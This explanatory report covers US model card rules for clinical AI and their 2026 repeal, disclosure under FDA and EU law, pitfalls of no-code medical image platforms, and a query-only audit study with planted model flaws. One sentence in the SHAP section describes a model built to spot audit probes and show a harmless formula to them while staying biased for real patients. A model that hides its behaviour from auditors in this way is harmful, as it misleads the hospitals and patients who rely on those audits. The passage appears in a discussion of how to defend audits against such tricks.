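People often call such a document a model card. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, explains that vendors had to write the descriptions in plain language. Vendors could show them on screen, let users click through to them or link to another page.

HTI-1 did not require vendors to run new tests. A developer that had never tested its model on patients from elsewhere could mark the external validation entries as unavailable. This still helped hospitals, since missing external validation is a good reason to test a tool before using it. But the rule gave the attributes only to users of the software, so patients, journalists and hospitals comparing vendors had no right to see them.

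### What a committee could learn about a sepsis score

Suppose a hospital's AI committee was considering version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in early 2025, a year before the first independent study of it across several health systems appeared. HTI-1 entitled the committee to know which patients were in the training data, whether the model used age or race, how well it performed on Epic's own test data, and who, if anyone, had validated it elsewhere. Epic's advice to disregard some scores from a patient's first hour would belong among the cautions the rule covered.

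The committee would still have lacked several facts that turned out to matter for version 1. None of the 31 attributes directly covered how the developer had decided which past patients had sepsis. Epic's definition of sepsis probably explains much of the gap between its own figures for version 1 and Michigan's, and the company could have filled in every attribute accurately without revealing that definition.

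The vendor also did not have to list every input. The development attributes covered demographics, social circumstances such as housing, and health assessments, but not medication orders. Version 1 used these orders as inputs, and researchers suspected that this let it repeat what doctors already knew. A committee might not have learned of these inputs from the attributes.

ONC let vendors choose which performance measures to report, so a vendor could give only an AUROC and nothing about false alarms. Even sensitivity and PPV at a stated threshold would not have shown the committee what to expect at its own hospital, because hospitals using version 2 needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

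Epic's customers could already get full details of how the company developed version 2, so HTI-1 may have added little for them. It probably mattered more to customers of vendors that had less documentation or were less willing to share it.

### Risk management

HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, and to set policies for how they acquired and used data. The analysis had to cover validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Vendors had to regularly review and update these practices and the attributes.

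That duty was meant to catch drift, the change in a model's accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Without it, an attribute sheet written when a model was new would gradually become misleading.

HTI-1 required vendors to publish only one part of their AI disclosures, a summary of their risk management. The summary described procedures, so a reader could learn that a company checked its models for bias without learning what the checks had found.

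### From proposal to repeal

HHS published the proposal to end these duties on 29 December 2025, less than a year after they took effect. ASTP/ONC, as the office was then called, titled the proposal *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, revised seven and left 19 alone. One of the revisions would have removed all the model card requirements.

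ASTP/ONC argued that removing criteria would probably not change how vendors' products behave, because vendors had consistently met many of them, in some cases for over a decade. That argument is reasonable for long-standing functions such as recording a patient's family history, but not for model cards, which vendors had been providing for less than a year. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's specific reasons for dropping model cards were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

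The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and was much narrower than the proposal. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39, but it still dropped all the AI duties. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, vendors no longer have to display the source attributes, keep the attributes and risk practices up to date, or carry out the risk management.

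The changes take effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress. The AI duties end on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog.

### The government's reasons

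ONC gave three reasons for dropping the AI duties. It said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first reason is believable, because a nurse answering an alert is unlikely to stop and read about a model's training data. In *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that supports the repeal, Gayed (2026) complains that vendors were paying engineers to build a screen that nobody read.

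But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some said that clinicians had never been the main readers of the disclosures, and that they served the hospital staff who buy tools, approve them and investigate when something goes wrong. A committee could read the attributes before a tool went live and later compare them with how the tool performed. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but still removed the requirement.

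People who comment on a proposed rule are not a representative sample, so a majority among them is weak evidence of what most hospitals wanted. But the commenters' argument is strong. If the problem was that the screen went unread at the bedside, ONC could have dropped the screen and kept the document, since HTI-1 already let vendors put the descriptions behind a link.

### What the disclosures cost and who would miss them

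HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save about $108 million a year. If these savings continue indefinitely, their present value is $1.55 billion at a 7% discount rate. The estimate covers the whole rule, and the AI duties are one part of it.

ONC had estimated that its proposal, which would have removed 34 criteria, would save almost the same amount, $1.53 billion. The similar estimates suggest that the criteria it kept accounted for little of the saving, though ONC may have changed some assumptions between the two.

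The proposal's estimate also leaves out work for hospitals. ASTP/ONC counted the time and effort vendors would save and expected the removals to create no costs. A hospital that used to read a model card now has to request the same information from each vendor, check that it is complete and ask again after each update.

ONC did take this kind of burden seriously elsewhere in the same rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after hospitals objected that they would have to verify these features themselves. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were most worried, since they can seldom dictate terms to a vendor.

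Gayed defends treating AI differently from security, arguing that security features should stay under federal rules because buyers can't easily check them, while the way vendors explain their models can be left to the market. This argument holds fairly well for performance, which a hospital with enough staff can measure on its own patients, but not for training data, because only the vendor knows which patients it left out. A small hospital that lacks the staff to test a model and the leverage to demand documents loses the most.

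ONC also said, correctly, that the duties affected a relatively limited group of developers, but that group includes the companies whose software runs in most hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those hospitals used models from their EHR vendor.

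The EHR Association (2026), the EHR vendors' trade group, said it was still studying HTI-5 but was pleased with several of the changes and with ONC's decision to abandon some proposals. Its short statement does not mention model cards.

### How complete and how widely read

There is little evidence on either side about how people used the disclosures. ONC's view that clinicians ignored them and the commenters' view that committees relied on them both seem plausible, but neither can replace a count of who opened the documents.

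Nong and colleagues' survey indirectly suggests who might have read the model cards. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Those hospitals had staff who could use a model card. The others had little besides the vendor's account, so they needed the card more but may have been less able to interpret it. The survey took place before the disclosure duty began, so it cannot show whether model cards changed anything.

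There is better evidence that vendors left out a good deal when disclosure was not required. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) compared Epic's customer documents for 12 of its models with the items listed in published reporting guidelines. The documents typically covered fewer than half of the applicable items. Some of the guidelines are very long, and a vendor could reasonably skip parts of them, but hospitals might see similar gaps again under voluntary disclosure.

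Hospitals and other health organisations have meanwhile been asking for more help with governing and evaluating AI tools. HHS leaders described these requests in June 2026, when they summarised the responses to a public request for information about AI (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

An inspection can reveal more about a tool than disclosure can. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with a Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for certain treatments. The agency that runs Medicare checked the pilot's six AI vendors during the first three months and sent compliance demands to four of them, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians reviewing the rest approved more than half of them, raising the figure to 84%.

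Those numbers come from comparing the tool's outputs with human decisions after it went into use, so no model card would have contained them. The agency kept them private, and they became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Hospitals can keep the same kind of record of their own tools, and many will now also try to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts.

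### What the other American regulators require

ONC's third reason was that other regulators already cover the safety of algorithms. HHS's 2024 nondiscrimination rule under the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But hospitals often cannot tell what a vendor's model uses. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose this, so its repeal leaves hospitals with less information to meet the same legal duty.

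In 2016, Congress exempted certain decision support software from FDA review, provided, among other conditions, that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside health records fall outside FDA review, which leaves the discrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them.

The FDA publishes a summary of most AI devices it clears. The summary gives the device's intended use, compares it with one already on the market and outlines the manufacturer's tests. Researchers have repeatedly found that these summaries lack the detail needed for an audit.

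*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviews the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. Manufacturers had tested 126 of the devices only on past records. The summaries of 59 devices did not give the number of patients or images in the test, and the median for the rest was 300. Only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned performance in different demographic groups.

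*A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices and found little improvement. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 82% did not give their ages. A hospital that treats many children or elderly people could not tell from most summaries whether the manufacturer had tested the device on similar patients.

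The FDA's reviewers see more than the public does, so a review may be thorough even if its public summary has little detail. But a hospital's committee has to decide from what it can see. HTI-1's attributes were more useful to a committee than these summaries. They had fixed headings, so a committee could notice a blank one, whereas an omission in an FDA summary is easy to miss.

### Medical AI in Europe

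In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU law. For most diagnostic AI, a private inspection company called a notified body must first check the manufacturer's technical file, which stays confidential. EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most AI software.

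European researchers have therefore had to rely on what vendors chose to publish. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, searched for studies of 100 CE-marked products. For 64 of them, they found no peer-reviewed evidence that the product worked. The share with peer-reviewed evidence had risen to about two-thirds in a later count of 173 products on the market in 2023, by a group that included some of the same researchers.

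A published accuracy study still gives a hospital little information about how a product was built. *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored 14 CE-marked radiology products on what their makers disclosed about topics including training data, ethical risks and limits on use. The scores were based on vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database. They ranged from 6% to 61% of the possible points, with a median of 29%. Information about training data was among the biggest gaps. The sample is small, but the products are in a fairly high risk class, for which a buyer might expect the fullest documents.

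The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, should eventually give European hospitals more information than HTI-1 gave American ones. It classes medical AI as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's approval. The manufacturer must then document the product's design, training data and testing, and build it to keep automatic logs. The instructions for hospitals must state the product's accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe its training data and how well it performs for particular groups of patients.

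Hospitals cannot rely on these duties yet. The Act as adopted applies them to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed changing the law on medical devices so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these devices. Manufacturers had argued that two overlapping sets of rules would make them document the same product twice.

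Even under the original text, the public would see little of this material. Manufacturers give the full technical documentation to notified bodies and, on request, to the authorities, and they give the instructions to the hospitals that use the product. The Act also sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but manufacturers do not have to register a product that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

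## Google Vertex AI and other no-code platforms for building medical image classifiers

HTI-1 and the AI Act are designed mainly for models that a company builds and a hospital buys. With a no-code platform, hospital staff build the model themselves from images they choose, but the platform company keeps many of the technical decisions secret.

Much of the early medical research on no-code platforms used Google's. Researchers know the current version as Vertex AI, but Google Cloud announced in 2026 that it was becoming part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

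### What the clinician does and what the platform decides

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and can destroy part of a person's sight before they notice. In August 2026, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, used Vertex AI to build a model that looks for it in photographs of the retina. They wrote no machine learning code and worked through a web page:

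1. They uploaded 9,540 photographs to Google's cloud storage with a file that gave each photograph's label. Half had the label "referable glaucoma", which means that the person should see a specialist.
2. They told the platform to put each photograph in exactly one of two categories.
3. They chose AutoML as the training method and set a maximum budget of eight node-hours. A node-hour is one machine working for one hour.
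4. They started the training, which finished in 1 hour and 53 minutes.
5. They read the results that the platform had calculated.
6. They deployed the model to an endpoint, an online service that receives a new photograph and returns a score for each category.

The uploaded file also divided the photographs into a training set of 7,632, a validation set of 954 and a test set of 954. The model learned from the training set. The platform used the validation set to check progress during training and kept the test set to measure the finished model.

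Between steps 4 and 5, the platform chose the network's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) and its training settings, as a machine learning engineer would otherwise have done. Google did not tell the researchers which architecture the platform had chosen or fully explain how it made the choice. *Cloud-Based Artificial Intelligence Classification of Common Intracranial Tumors on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Nawathey, Bachir and colleagues, 2026), a study from an overlapping team, reports that the researchers also could not see the range of models the platform had searched, how it had processed the images or how quickly it had adjusted the parameters.

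As with Epic's score, a hospital can measure how often such a model is right without knowing how it works internally. But that measurement is reliable only if the test is sound, and the platform's default test can be badly misleading.

### How to read the glaucoma results

The platform reported an average precision of 0.974, where 1.0 is perfect. Average precision summarises how high precision (the machine learning term for PPV) stays as the threshold falls and recall (sensitivity) rises.

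At the default threshold of 0.50, the platform also gave an overall precision and recall of 92.5% each. The two figures match because they cover both categories at once and each photograph gets exactly one label, so every mistake is a false alarm for one category and a missed case for the other. Both figures therefore equal the share of photographs that the model labelled correctly. They do not give the chance that a flagged patient has glaucoma.

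The results for each category are more useful. For referable glaucoma, the model's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 94%.

Bachir and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They used the labels as supplied and did not regrade the photographs. The dataset's developer had already cropped, centred and resized every image, so the result may not hold for photographs straight from a clinic's camera. They also had no images from another source for external validation.

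### When one patient is in both sets

Bachir and colleagues' dataset was divided by photograph, not by patient, so one person's left eye could be in the training set and the right eye in the test set. A person's two eyes tend to look alike, and a clinic often photographs them minutes apart with the same camera. This overlap between the sets, called leakage, can let a model score well on the test by recognising incidental features of the person or session instead of disease.

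Leakage is likely whenever patients have several images. If a random 80% of images go to the training set and one of a patient's two images is in the test set, the other has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. If the patient has ten images, at least one of the other nine is almost certain to be in the training set.

In *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, Jungo and Hewer (2023), pathologists in Bern, tested Google's AutoML and Microsoft's Custom Vision on microscope images of brain tissue. In one experiment they took 500 images of a single type of tumour, from 51 cases, and labelled each image by whether its case number was odd or even, which nothing in the tissue could reveal.

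Google's platform reported precision and recall of 80.8%, and Microsoft's reported 78%. Jungo and Hewer then tested both models on images from new cases. Google's model correctly classified 82% of images from odd-numbered cases but only 34% from even-numbered ones. Microsoft's model correctly classified 88% and 6%. Averaged over the two labels, Google's model scored 58% and Microsoft's 47%, which the researchers judged to be pure chance. The models had apparently learned random differences between individual cases, and the platforms had tested them on other images from the same cases.

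A further experiment supports that explanation. Jungo and Hewer took 67 cases and put half of each case's images under one label and half under the other, so that recognising a case no longer revealed its label. Both platforms then reported about 45%.

When the labels reflected a real difference between the images, the platforms' own figures were close to the models' results on new cases. For telling gliomas (tumours that start in the brain) from cancers that had spread to the brain, Google's platform reported 98.4% and Microsoft's 96.9%, and the models classified between 95% and 98% of images from new cases correctly. Leakage therefore does not make every good result false, but a hospital cannot tell a sound model from a worthless one by the platform's figures alone.

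The glaucoma result is probably less inflated than the odd-and-even one, because people usually have fewer retinal photographs than a tumour case has microscope images. Bachir and colleagues named the risk but could not measure it. The brain scan study by Nawathey and colleagues is harder to interpret. Its model classified 5,335 MRI images as one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour, with 99.2% precision and 99.1% recall. An MRI scan is a stack of thin slices, and neighbouring slices can look nearly identical. The public dataset had no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not rule out that neighbouring slices were in both the training and test sets.

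Vertex AI does not group images by patient when it splits a dataset. By default, it assigns them at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, according to Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models*. The document says this "works well in most cases", but it does not work well for most medical data, because images from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Staff can override the default by sorting the image list by patient and assigning every image to a set before they upload the file.

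The vendor LandingAI also divides images automatically by default and allows manual assignment. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Split an Image Dataset into Training and Validation Sets* explains that the company's ModelArts platform allocates images at random and does not let users assign them. The software company Ultralytics warns in a training guide, *splits that tell the truth*, that its own tool's dialog for dividing images reassigns them at random. The guide advises dividing medical data by patient.

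On any platform, a hospital can keep some patients' images out of the upload and test the finished model on them, as Jungo and Hewer did.

### When half the test images show disease

Referable glaucoma is far less common in a screening programme than in Bachir and colleagues' test set, so the model's PPV would be much lower in screening. The calculation below applies the model's 91% sensitivity and 94% specificity to 10,000 people, assuming that 3% have referable glaucoma.

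| | Half have it, as in the test set | 3% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with referable glaucoma | 5,000 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,550 | 273 |
| Missed | 450 | 27 |
| People without it | 5,000 | 9,700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 300 | 582 |
| PPV | 94% | 32% |

In the screening programme, about two in three referrals would be unnecessary. The model would still label 94% of people correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would label about 97% correctly. To make half of its referrals correct without missing more cases, the model would need a specificity of about 97%.

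Average precision also depends on how common the disease is, so the figure of 0.974 would fall too. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but the researchers did not report it from the platform. Sensitivity and specificity may also shift in practice, because a screening programme may find more early disease, which is harder to see.

Balancing a test set is a sensible way to estimate sensitivity and specificity. If only 3% of 954 photographs showed glaucoma, the test would include about 29 cases, too few to measure sensitivity with any confidence. The hospital still has to work out the positive predictive value (PPV) for its own patients, because the platform's results page does not calculate it.

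### Clinical tools that the platforms lack

Hospitals usually store scans in DICOM, a standard format that keeps an image together with details such as the patient's identity and the scanner's settings. Google Cloud's *Prepare image training data for classification* lists five formats for training images, including JPEG and PNG but not DICOM, so staff have to convert the files first. Conversion can remove the information staff need to group images by patient, because an ordinary picture file normally has no patient number attached.

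Google's guide also says that its AutoML models are "optimized for photographs of objects in the real world". It advises that if a person could not learn to assign a label after looking at the image for a second or two, a model probably cannot learn it either. Many medical judgements take longer. For example, in *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, Shenoy, Samra and colleagues (2026) built models to recognise papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure in the skull, and to grade its severity. They report that agreement between specialists on the standard grading scale can be as low as 49%.

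The study was only partly code-free. The team used a Python package to convert the scanner's proprietary files to PNG images. The platforms returned only a confidence score for each category, so the team also used its own script to calculate sensitivity and the other measures.

A hospital also has to choose an operating point, the threshold at which the model flags a patient. Vertex AI shows how precision and recall change with the threshold, but it calculates them on the test images, half of which may show disease. In *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, a tutorial for clinicians, Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2023) criticize many platforms for giving results at a single threshold, which can make a model look better than it is.

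Results for subgroups are missing too. Vertex AI broke down the glaucoma results by diagnosis, but Bachir and colleagues list no measures by age, sex, ethnicity or type of camera. To find out whether a model misses more disease in older patients, a hospital would have to save each prediction and match it to the patient's record. Jungo and Hewer found that Google's and Microsoft's platforms showed misclassified images without their file names, which made it hard to trace a mistake to a case.

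An auditor can examine a model more closely if the hospital holds a copy. Google Cloud's *Export AutoML Edge models* states that customers can export only "Edge" models, which are designed to run on a customer's own devices. An Edge model cannot make predictions on Google's platform. A user in a Google forum thread, *Can I export a my model for internal usage ?*, found that the export button appears only for users who selected the Edge option, so a hospital should decide before training whether it will want a copy.

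The table compares four platforms on these two points. The export entries for the last three come from Thirunavukarasu and colleagues' 2023 survey of 19 platforms and may be out of date.

| Platform | Can staff keep each patient's images in one set? | Can the hospital export the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Yes, by marking every image | Only an Edge model |
| Amazon Rekognition | Yes, by dividing the images themselves | No |
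| Medic Mind | Yes, by dividing the images themselves | Yes |
| Huawei ModelArts | No | No |

Google's platform is losing explanation tools. The 2023 survey reports that it offers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Google Cloud will shut down its explanation service, Vertex Explainable AI, on 16 March 2027, and suggests open-source alternatives. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the three platforms they used had a built-in function for saliency maps.

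A hospital can find some faults by testing a model on unusual images. Jungo and Hewer trained a model on a few images of lung and liver, and it seemed to distinguish the two accurately. But it classified a small piece of liver on an empty background as lung. It had probably learned to tell them apart by how much of the image the tissue filled, since lung is full of air spaces. Adding a few liver images with empty space to the training data fixed the error.

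### What it costs

Building a model is cheap. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* lists image training at $3.465 per node-hour, so the glaucoma model's budget of eight node-hours comes to $27.72.

Google charges $1.375 an hour to keep a model deployed, even if nobody sends it an image. A clinic that left the glaucoma model running for a year would pay $12,045, more than 400 times the cost of training it. An older version of the service could scale down to zero when idle, but the current one cannot.

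| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a cloud model | 8 node-hours at $3.465 | $27.72 |
| Hosting it for a year | 8,760 hours at $1.375 | $12,045 |
| Training an Edge model instead | 8 node-hours at $18 | $144 |

Google also sells batch prediction at $2.222 per node-hour, which lets the clinic submit images in groups without a permanent endpoint. If each night's photographs took one node-hour, a year would cost about $811. An Edge model costs $116 more to train, but avoiding Google's hosting fee recovers that in less than four days. The clinic then needs its own computer and someone to maintain it.

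Google Cloud's *Train an image classification model* lists a minimum budget of eight node-hours for a cloud model and a default of 192, which would cost $665 if the platform used them all. According to the guide, the actual cost will not exceed the budget. In another forum thread, *Vertex AI training pricing*, one user reported paying for all eight node-hours after a 45-minute run.

These figures exclude the cost of the specialists who label the images and the staff who test the model on new patients. For a serious clinical project, those costs are likely to be larger, and a no-code platform does not remove them.

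### Comparing the commercial platforms

In the best-known test of its kind, Korot, Guan and colleagues compared six commercial platforms on four sets of eye images in 2021. Later researchers interpret its results differently. Jungo and Hewer report that the major platforms performed similarly and that models built by specialists were not consistently better. Elangovan, Lim and Ting (2024), in *A comparative study of an on premise AutoML solution*, take it as a sign that the choice of platform still matters. The companies have since changed their products, so the 2021 ranking is now of little use to buyers.

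In a more recent comparison, Shenoy and colleagues used 813 images from 289 patients at a hospital trust in Leicester, England, and put all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. They built one model on each of three platforms to distinguish between papilloedema, normal optic nerves and drusen, which are harmless-looking deposits that can make a nerve appear swollen. The distinction matters because papilloedema can be a sign of a brain tumour.

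Amazon Rekognition had the highest average AUROC, 0.92, against 0.87 for both Google Vertex and Medic Mind. Of the 65 papilloedema images in the test set, Amazon's and Google's models each misclassified two as normal, and Medic Mind's misclassified six.

The researchers also built models to tell severe papilloedema from mild or moderate cases. F1 is a single score that combines precision and recall.

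| Platform | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 69% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Google Vertex | 85% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Medic Mind | 100% | 65% | 0.79 |

Amazon's and Medic Mind's models have the same F1 but would have very different effects in a clinic. Amazon's model found nearly all the severe cases, but about three in ten of its "severe" labels were wrong. Medic Mind's "severe" labels were all correct, but its model missed about a third of the severe cases. Most doctors would rather have Amazon's model as a warning system. The difference is partly due to each model's default threshold, and a different threshold might make the two behave more alike.

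The test set was small, all the images came from one hospital, and a few patients could change the ranking. The researchers would also have struggled to explain why Amazon's model did better, because Amazon and Google do not disclose the networks their software selects. Medic Mind lets users choose a network, and the team picked EfficientNet.

### Running AutoML on the hospital's own computer

Hospitals can also use open-source AutoML software on their own machines, so patients' images never go to a cloud that a foreign company may own. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that privacy rules may make this the only option. But the five tools in their survey that were entirely free and ran locally all required coding.

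One of the five is AutoKeras, developed by researchers at Texas A&M University. It builds and trains a series of candidate networks and keeps the best. Elangovan and colleagues tried it on five public sets of medical images, using a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and ten candidates per task. They compared it with four standard networks adapted to each task in the usual way. Of the four, DenseNet201 had the highest or joint-highest AUROC on every task.

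| Task | AutoKeras AUROC | DenseNet201 AUROC | AutoKeras training (minutes) | DenseNet201 training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 1.00 | 0.98 | 544 | 27 |
| Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI | 0.68 | 0.77 | 206 | 40 |
| Diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2,901 | 103 |
| Glaucoma on retinal photographs | 1.00 | 0.98 | 29 | 5 |
| Skin cancer on photographs of moles | 0.95 | 0.95 | 91 | 14 |

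AutoKeras clearly outperformed the standard networks on diabetic eye disease but did clearly worse on Alzheimer's disease. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of Alzheimer's cases, its specificity was 31%, meaning it would wrongly flag about seven in ten people without the disease. Specificity was 48% for DenseNet201 and 50% for VGG16, an older network. Elangovan and colleagues point out that AutoKeras trained its networks from scratch, while the standard ones had already learned general features from a large collection of everyday photographs, which may have helped on a difficult dataset.

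The other three results were close. The glaucoma test had only 143 images, so AutoKeras's lead in accuracy, 98% against 94%, comes to about six images. A specialist would normally tune the standard networks further, so they were not an especially strong baseline. The study shows that a free tool can compete with a routine approach, but it did not test AutoKeras against Google's or Amazon's platforms.

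Training on diabetic eye disease took 2,901 minutes, or about two days, for 11,665 images. Google trained the glaucoma model on 7,632 images in under two hours, although the tasks and hardware differ too much for a fair comparison. Two days is acceptable for a hospital that trains a model once a year, but slow for one that wants to try 20 versions. When Elangovan and colleagues let AutoKeras try 100 candidates instead of ten, the pneumonia task took 5,181 minutes on two graphics cards instead of 415, and the results were no better.

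Unlike the researchers who used Vertex AI, Elangovan and colleagues could report which networks the software had chosen. For pneumonia, it picked a version of EfficientNet with about 64 million parameters. For skin cancer, a simple network with 19,457 parameters did best. An auditor could inspect the structure of either network and run it again.

### Updates and shutdowns

Anyone can download the public photographs used in the glaucoma study and repeat every step, but they may well get a different model. Bachir and colleagues acknowledge that Google can change the underlying software, so reproducing the result depends on the version that was running in August 2026. Jungo and Hewer saw several updates to both of their platforms over the years they worked on their study. They also tested their models twice on the same images of new tumour cases. Microsoft's results were the same both times,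 but Google's model recognised 179 of the 188 glioma images in one run and 181 in the other. A difference that small would rarely matter to a patient, but it shows that an auditor who repeats a test may not get the same result.

Shutdowns are a bigger obstacle. Google Cloud closed the original AutoML Vision, its image service before Vertex AI, on 31 July 2024. Customers could move to Vertex AI, which Google says has all the same functions. However, a model retrained there is a new model, so a hospital using it for patients would have to validate it again.

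When a vendor retires an AI service, the replacement may be a different kind of product. Google stopped letting customers train AutoML models to classify text in September 2024 and kept existing models available only until June 2025. It directed customers to Gemini, its general-purpose language model. A hospital that had built a classifier for pathology reports would have had nine months to replace it with a system that works differently and fails in different ways. When Google closed another service, Legacy AI Platform Prediction, in April 2025, it deleted all customers' models and the records attached to them.

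Google's list of shutdowns gives no end date for image classification on Vertex AI, but a hospital that relies on such a model should keep what an auditor would need if the service closed: the images, the labels, a record of which patients were in each set, and the model's score for every test image. With an Edge model or one built in AutoKeras, the hospital can also keep the model and the version of the software that runs it.

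## A 2026 experiment in auditing clinical models through queries alone

Outsiders have a harder time finding out what a model computes and which patients it gets wrong than measuring how often it is right, whether the model comes from Epic or from a no-code platform. Liu and Yang (2026), two researchers in Tianjin, China, tested how much an outsider can learn by sending a model invented patients and reading the scores it returns. In November 2026, they reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that a language model had found nearly all the flaws they had hidden in models trained on stroke patients, but had also reported hundreds of problems that were tiny or did not exist.

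Their method builds on the post hoc explanations that researchers have used for years.

### Explaining a model from outside

A feature attribution divides one patient's score among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages the results over every possible order.

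Suppose, to invent an example, that a sepsis model has only two inputs: the patient's lactate and whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

| Lactate | Antibiotics ordered | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 10% |
| High | No | 20% |
| Normal | Yes | 25% |
| High | Yes | 45% |

A patient with high lactate and an antibiotic order has a risk of 45%, which is 35 points above the starting point of 10%. If lactate is added first, it raises the risk by 10 points, and the antibiotic order then raises it by 25. If the antibiotic order is added first, it raises the risk by 15 points, and lactate then raises it by 20. On average, lactate accounts for 15 points and the antibiotic order for 20, which together make 35.

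This is useful to a doctor because it shows that more than half of the increase comes from the doctor's own decision to order antibiotics. But a reader could easily underestimate the effect of lactate. If the lactate were normal, the risk would fall by 20 points, to 25%, rather than by the 15 points that SHAP assigns to it, because the two inputs reinforce each other and SHAP splits the extra risk between them.

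A real model has more inputs. Epic's first sepsis score had 50, which can be present or absent in more than a quadrillion combinations, so the software has to estimate the averages from a sample. It usually fills in the absent inputs with values from other patients, which can produce patients who could not exist. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend such methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but acknowledge that this leaves SHAP open to manipulation. A developer could write a model that recognises the impossible patients and uses a harmless formula for them and a biased one for real patients, and the explanation would not reveal the bias. Cinà and colleagues recommend leaving improbable patients out of the calculation.

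For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence on the output. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel has no meaning of its own. If the map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Glucose and body mass index in a health record have clear meanings, so a doctor can judge whether they are sensible reasons for a high score. Many heat maps also require gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital with black-box access has to cover or alter parts of the image instead and see how the output changes.

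A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst fits to the original model's outputs. Analysts often measure its faithfulness by R-squared, the share of the variation in the original scores that the surrogate reproduces, where 1.0 is a perfect match. A surrogate can have a high R-squared and still be badly wrong about a small group of patients, because a small group has little effect on the overall figure.

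### Hiding the flaws

Liu and Yang used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They used 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained models on the first 11,749 patients enrolled to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months.

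The researchers built four kinds of model for each outcome: a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a small neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. On the patients who joined later, all eight models had an AUROC between 0.789 and 0.794.

Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and added one flaw to each copy, which gave 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. They measured the flaws in log-odds, the scale on which these models add up the effects of their inputs. Lowering the log-odds by 1.0 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%, and a risk of 20% into 8%.

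| Kind of flaw | An example that they planted | Patients affected | Runs that found this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group whose risk is too low | Women who have lost half their field of vision get a much lower risk of death | 8% | 24 of 24 |
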